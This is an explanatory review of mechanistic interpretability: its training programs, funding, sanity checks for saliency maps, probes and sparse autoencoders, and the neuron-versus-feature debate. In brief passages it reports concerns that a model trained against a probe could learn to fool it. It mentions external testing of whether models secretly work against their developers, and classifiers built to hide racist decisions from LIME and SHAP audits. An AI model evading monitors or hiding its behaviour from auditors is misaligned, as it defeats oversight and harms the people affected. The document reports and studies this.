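Short training programs let people enter the field quickly. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which began in 2021 and pairs newcomers with established researchers. In summer 2024, MATS scholars spent ten weeks in Berkeley on projects in mechanistic interpretability and other areas of AI safety. Nanda became one of the program's most active mentors. By September 2025 he had supervised about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at major AI companies.

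ARENA, a program in London, teaches the engineering skills that such projects need. Callum McDougall wrote much of its course and later explained one of the heads in the indirect-object circuit. Anyone can work through the exercises online. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited teaching materials as well as research, and gave ARENA's as an example.

Free software also made it easier to start interpretability research. After leaving Anthropic in 2022, Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the activations of open models. A student can use it to try activation patching in a few lines of code. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets people look up a feature and see the text that activates it. A former MATS scholar co-founded its parent organization, Decode Research.

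Few researchers outside large AI labs could afford to train large collections of sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of two of its open models, so a student with a laptop could study them without having to train them. DeepMind reported that the training took over 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 175,000 hours. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, excluding the cost of running the models and storing about 20 petabytes of activations.

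### The workshops grow

ICML hosted the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in July 2024, and NeurIPS hosted the second in December 2025. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, reports that the second drew over 600 people. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the third workshop's program around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

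The third workshop took place at ICML in July 2026, seven months after the second, and received more than twice as many submissions. Some of that growth came from AI. The program chairs read hundreds of abstracts and thought a noticeable share looked like "AI slop". Although they were experts on the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They rejected the clearest cases at once, but others still reached the reviewers. Submission counts from 2026 are therefore a poor measure of how many people work in the field. The rest of the conference was growing too. ICML (2026) reported 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier.

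### Charities and governments

Much of the early money outside the AI companies came from charities concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. When Open Philanthropy asked for research proposals on AI alignment in 2021, Olah, who had named the approach, wrote the description of the interpretability work it wanted. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety, with interpretability as one of many topics.

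Companies also paid for outside research. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI, including interpretability.

The US government had earlier funded explainable AI through DARPA. More recently, the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project at Northeastern University led by David Bau, whose group had developed Network Dissection. The project runs large open models on shared computers so academics can study their internals remotely. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA program on interpretability, control and robustness. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, open to interpretability projects as well.

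### Goodfire and OpenAI

Private investors soon put far more into a single startup, Goodfire, which was founded in 2024 and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, had helped extract chess concepts from AlphaZero. Liv Gorton, another early researcher, had found InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. In April 2025 Goodfire announced a $50 million investment led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic also took part, in what Longterm Wiki describes as its first direct investment in another company. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought its total funding to $209 million, according to Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

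Goodfire began with sparse autoencoders. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, it released two for DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It has since moved toward using interpretability to change how models learn. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two of Goodfire's founders, describes the first example of this, a probe that detects when a model is making things up. Goodfire uses the probe both to steer the model while it runs and to reward it during further training.

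Critics worry that a model trained with a probe could learn to fool it. For similar reasons, Nanda and Amodei had both advised against using interpretability tools in training. A company that sells models has a commercial reason to use the tools in training if that improves its models.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and considered buying it for at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, as The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve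 detectors at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good another way.

The two companies did agree on a smaller arrangement. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organizations that would examine the company's models from the inside. Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

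Altman had earlier promised outside researchers the same access as employees. The program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Goodfire is also in an unusual position for an assessor because one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of it and OpenAI recently considered buying it. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

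### Following Anthropic

New results from Anthropic often set the direction for other researchers. Many groups followed its October 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list ten works by other researchers from 2024 alone. Anthropic's demonstration of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in May 2024 added to the excitement. For most of the next year, some junior researchers thought sparse autoencoders were the only way to do interpretability, although few studies had compared them with other methods.

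Part of the reason was practical. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers metrics to improve, such as reconstruction error, and each small change to the method could become a paper. Researchers could finish such a change in a ten-week project, but not a new theory of how networks compute. Once Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia existed, a project on sparse autoencoders was easier to start than one on almost anything else.

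But the same tools and programs also helped people find the method's faults. Participants in a London training program identified feature absorption, in which a feature has exceptions that its top examples don't reveal, by studying Gemma Scope and other public dictionaries. Following a well-known laboratory's lead is also reasonable when it can study models whose internals nobody else can access.

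A research group's reputation matters more when its field has no agreed tests. Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that interpretability is too young for fixed benchmarks, because they could keep researchers improving old ideas instead of looking for new ones. That is a real danger, but Anthropic can count on readers without a benchmark. A little-known group has a better chance of being noticed if it can beat a famous method on a shared test.

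Image models received less attention in this period, even though the mechanistic approach had begun with them. The organizers of a workshop on vision sought crowdfunding and wrote in Manifund's *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision* that the shift to language models was leaving a gap in the understanding of vision.

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that some of the field's generous funding could disappear if the AI safety community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was turning away from full reverse-engineering, and Goodfire raised $150 million two months later. Goodfire's investors were paying for tools that could improve models, and improving a model does not require understanding the whole network.

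## Do explanations describe what the network learned and uses?

People who fund interpretability to improve models or make them safer need its explanations to be true of the network. An explanation can look convincing just because it matches what a person already sees in the input. One check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A method that describes what networks learn should give clearly different results for this network than for a trained one. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers ran controls of this kind on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and found that all three could produce good-looking results when there was little or nothing to find.

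### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on image classifiers:

- **Random weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map at each step with the original.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

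If explanations stay the same after someone randomly shuffles the diagnoses for a set of CT scans, they cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to make the pictures sharper, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a small bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, changed almost at once.

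Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. They explained the similarity for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. The same neurons are active across a plain sky, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern of active neurons changes at the edge of a wing, so the gradient changes too, even if the weights are random. Someone who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" may then conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape.

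### Disputes over the saliency test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of those pixels a score of zero for any network, and two lists that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation even if their other entries are random. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the scores for the trained and the randomized network fell to about 0.4, which is what they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

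The remaining similarity comes from the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ in the formula, which copies the image into the map. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) dropped this factor in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the maps of a randomized image network soon looked random. For a BERT model that classified sentence sentiment, the scores changed after randomization with or without the factor.

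In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that guided backpropagation had failed the sanity check because of the choice of task. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit, but the map of a random network may do so too. They therefore built pictures from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

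The test can also reward bad methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise scores close to the best possible, because one noise map never resembles another. They also showed that randomizing a network from the output end leaves the early layers intact, and those layers largely determine which parts of an image can matter. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's answer, guided backpropagation predicted the effect much better than plain gradients.

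In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues repaired the test in two versions. One averages out noise, and the other measures how much more complex the maps become after full randomization. When they used the second version to compare ten methods, none was consistently best. A reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had foreseen this, writing in the reviews NIPS published that the tests could identify bad explanations but could not really identify good ones. The original warning still holds, since a map can look convincing when the network has learned nothing, but the test is much weaker for ranking methods.

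### Random labels for words

Probes raise a related doubt, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, the number of parts of speech in their data. "Cabinet" might get label 12 wherever it occurs. Nothing about English helps with this task, so the probe has to memorize each word's label. They defined

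selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results in percent for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large one can memorize almost anything, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

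Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word itself is easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the control, that a model's vectors cannot contain what the control task requires. The paper describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another experiment in the paper pointed the opposite way.

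### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so there are no labels to shuffle. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, returned to random weights instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. It tested each description by using it to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of passages.

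For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. This can happen because a transformer with random weights still gives the word "cabinet" the same starting vector every time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "cabinet", and that feature is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped to near chance.

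Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with another measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as abstract features should. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Earlier results were more favorable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues replied that chess differs from language, where a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept. A knight fork is a useful concept in chess but does not have to be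 rare.

Their result weakens claims that rest on average description scores, such as the claim that one dictionary is better than another. They did not argue that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and their result does not affect claims about features that researchers have tested by intervention, such as the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Explanations built to mislead

So far the misleading explanations were accidents. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Dylan Slack, Sameer Singh and colleagues produced one on purpose. Singh had helped invent LIME. Both methods query a model with altered copies of an input, and those copies often describe people who could not exist. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognize them and built a classifier that

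1. decides by race alone if the input looks like a real person;
2. decides by a harmless, irrelevant feature if the input looks like an altered copy.

Every real defendant would get a racist decision, while LIME and SHAP would mostly examine the harmless rule. Race disappeared from the example LIME explanations and was considerably less prominent, but still visible, in the SHAP ones. An auditor who can only query a company's model therefore can't rely on either method to prove that the model is fair. Researchers were still working on defenses in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

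In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied the same idea to feature visualization. Images made by optimization don't look like photographs, so a network can contain a circuit that tells the two apart. A neuron in such a network responds normally to photographs, but its visualization shows whatever picture an attacker chose.

Both attacks require someone to tamper with the model, and most developers have no reason to do that to their own models. But Geirhos and colleagues also studied an ordinary network and found that visualizations and photographs of the same class activated quite different neurons in much of the network. A visualization may therefore strongly activate a neuron through a pathway that photographs seldom activate. This is a reason to also test neurons on real and drawn images, as the Circuits team did with its curve detectors.

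### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers expected interventions to settle such doubts, since they could change the network and measure what happened. Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2, then changed facts by editing one of those layers. The successful edits seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts correctly.

If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and found almost no relationship between the tracing effect and the success of the edit. How well an edit worked depended on which layer they edited, and the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing to the prediction. They could often override a fact by editing a layer not identified by tracing. Of the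 other kinds of edit they tried, only one that closely resembled the tracing procedure showed a relationship, and it was weak.

The tracing and editing results can both be correct. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back the original answer, but an edit can work at a different layer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edited layer can add "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh a "Paris" that came from elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

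### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Methods such as distributed alignment search look for a direction in the activations that carries a variable, then test it by patching only that direction. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can go wrong. A small network that outputs its own input is enough to see the problem:

| Neuron | Activation for input x | Weight to the output |
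|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | x | 1 |

Only C carries the input to the output. A contains the input but has no effect, and B could affect the output but is always zero.

For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along A and B, replacing its value for the first input with its value for the second. This adds 2 to both neurons and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as it would if the network stored its input along that direction. But the patch worked by switching on B, which the network never uses. Patching A alone or B alone leaves the output at 1.

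Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They also found them in factual recall, and showed that patching such a direction is closely related to the kind of edit Meng and colleagues had made. This could explain Hase's result, because an edit might work by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, replied in early 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered clearly sensible explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply narrows the problem, but the three-neuron network shows that it remains. A successful patch proves that a direction can control the output, but showing that the network normally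 uses that direction requires further tests.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests so many small regions that some will appear active by chance, and the usual correction for this removes the result. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers missed the point because the famous picture shows only the uncorrected result.

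*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. They propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against random networks. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

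If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match it, p is about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

They tried this test on probes, comparing those on the trained model with those on copies with random layers. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance using only the word vectors of a small Pythia model. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers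 the difference from the random copies was clear. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Controls of this kind are now common for the older methods. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists randomization tests among the ways to evaluate saliency methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies one to its new method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's control task. Heap and colleagues recommended random baselines for sparse autoencoders because such baselines were not yet routine. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since p can fall below 0.05 with only 20 copies, and some controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations, need at most one run of the model.

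Comparison with a random network can rule out an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behavior and reports A as the circuit, while another who switches off A reports B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and equally simple, and both would easily outperform a random network.

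Further interventions settle this case. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B alone cannot predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Large models have redundant parts too, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but which parts take over can depend on the input, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

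## Are neurons or learned directions the right parts to study?

Before switching off part of a network, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part. From late 2023, most mechanistic researchers chose to study the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn, because they believed superposition had made single neurons impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the evidence for that belief, argued that the belief was mistaken.

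### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Attempts to describe what individual neurons do have had little success. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% were interpretable by their most generous measure. In Anthropic's blind ratings for interpretability that year, the median neuron scored 0, far below the median SAE feature.

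Even a neuron that looks readable can be misinterpreted. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset seemed to have a different one. Any dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so its top sentences show only part of what a neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues also saw this effect for combinations of neurons, so their warning applies to learned directions too.

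### Two runs, two dictionaries

A network's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it, while an SAE's dictionary depends on the random numbers its training starts from. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B and varied only the random start. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. Two dictionaries could differ and both be right if the model has more features than either can hold. But a researcher with only one can't tell which features another run would have found.

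The errors also add up when SAEs are inserted at several layers, which tracing a circuit of SAE features requires. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting just one leading SAE usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

Even a perfect dictionary would leave the connections between features hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features must share the limited space of the residual stream. If one feature writes the direction d and a later feature reads the direction e, the weight between them is e · d. Two neighbors in the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* are 72° apart, which gives a weight of 0.31 even if the features are unrelated. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights connected features that were never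 active together across millions of tokens.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether directions stand for concepts at all. On the usual view, a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradients to find a single direction in which vectors of different lengths steered a language model toward four different tasks. Hewitt also found two vectors that steered toward different tasks but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

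With neurons that have a cutoff at zero, changing only a vector's length can change which behavior it affects. Suppose a vector of length x reaches two neurons, P = max(0, x − 1) and Q = max(0, x − 3), and one behavior depends on P − 2Q while another depends on Q. Those two values are 1 and 0 at length 2, and 0 and 2 at length 5.

A search can find vectors that the model would never produce itself, so these experiments don't show that the directions in ordinary use behave this way. Hewitt anticipated this objection and replied that nobody has defined what makes a steering vector natural, and that vectors found using gradients steer better than the supposedly natural ones. Hewitt grants that some directions may still be truly linear. Even so, successful steering at one strength is weak evidence of what a direction means.

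### Another look at InceptionV1

Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, begins with the image model that first raised doubts about studying neurons. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responded to a V shape found in both. If so, plain drawings of a V should activate it. The V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responded to cats' legs.

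The other example was the circuit in which a car detector fed into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons at 1 each, while a dog activates only one of them. A later neuron that adds the three activations, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to 0 would output 1 for the car and 0 for the dog. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 uses this combination, so the network was not storing anything in it.

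Cammarata then retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers had since made to help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds. If lack of room caused the mixing, the smallest versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

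This is the best evidence in the essay, because superposition predicted a different result. Some features could still be combinations of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* had found curve detectors of that kind, which someone checking neurons one by one would miss. The evidence also doesn't settle anything about language models, whose neurons had stayed hard to interpret even when Anthropic let only one be active at a time.

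### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

In many current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them. The gate is close to zero unless its input is positive, but the up value can have either sign, so the product, which is the neuron's activation, can too. If w is the neuron's output vector, activations of 5 and −5 add 5w and −5w to the stream. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

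In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Some of the unrelated functions that neurons appeared to have were artifacts of the tools used to study them. For example, one neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to unrelated passages. In many of those passages, the next word was "boat", but the tool missed this because it analyzed only the earlier text.

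The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata says. Counting weaker activations usually increases the number of things a neuron responds to. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone also has to decide whether two of these things are related, and under a loose enough standard almost any two are.

Counting poles separately also makes neurons look cleaner. In the simplest example of superposition, two unrelated features share one number, which is positive for one feature and negative for the other. A neuron that did this would count as two clean poles.

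### Goodfire's experiments

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Bushnaq had complained that figures like this make damage to a good model look milder than it is, since a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. On that estimate, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.029²⁰, or about 1.8. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary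 did far more damage, but this test is easier, because the remaining neurons are the model's own and nobody had to explain them.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that caused them and the neurons that used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic but had only a few groups. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare group for tornadoes.

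AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, because a vague description can be enough to rule it out.
- A model used a description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the method could restore.
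- From a description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most convincing of these tests because it uses the explanation inside the model. But it covers only strong activations, and the paper's results show that descriptions are less precise for weaker ones.

### The neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to a model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron made "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of the neuron, based on the texts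 that activated it, didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into words. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

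The 1% figure is narrower in scope than it seems. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so it could miss other concepts that a neuron adds. A neuron with one effect can also have several causes. For example, someone who used the "John" neuron to detect talk of password cracking would get false alarms from discussions of Bible study.

Neurons have the practical advantage of staying in place when developers train a model further. This let Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron before and after retraining.

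### Hunches and sparsity

Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, but many readers took it as much more. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed much overall. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

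Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if customers believe that models are easy to read. The models in its studies are open, though, so outsiders can check the results. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) but regretted that nobody knows whether it applies to AI companies' closed models.

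One outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The results were mixed, as larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold.

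| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This comes to about 4,600 neurons per layer for the largest Gemma model, which has 62 layers. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at the layer they covered, but they also lost more of the model's abilities.

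The headline figure of 7.8% active neurons for Goodfire's model also excluded an expert that processes every token, which the researchers had left untouched. With that expert included, the share is about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are selected from a single ranking. Someone who could read every neuron would therefore still have a great deal to read, though none of this shows that the neurons are unreadable. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They have not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it receives. According to the same post, the nonprofit Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

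### Pieces of the weights

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of dividing up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed it in 2025. They look for simple matrices that add up to the network's weights, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. For example:

```
[2 1]   [1.5 1.5]   [ 0.5 -0.5]
[1 2] = [1.5 1.5] + [-0.5  0.5]
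```

Each row of the matrix on the left holds one neuron's weights. For the input (1, 1), the neurons' sums are 3 and 3, and both come entirely from the first piece. For (1, −1), the sums are 1 and −1, and both come entirely from the second. If the network only receives these two kinds of input, each calculation needs both neurons but only one piece, so the pieces describe the computation better than the neurons do.

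In a real network, training has to find the pieces. It penalizes any difference between their sum and the original weights, any change in the output when supposedly unneeded pieces are removed, and the number of pieces in use. Because the pieces add up to the whole network, the method leaves no separate error term like an SAE's. But researchers still have to choose how strongly to penalize the number of pieces, and that choice can change which pieces training finds.

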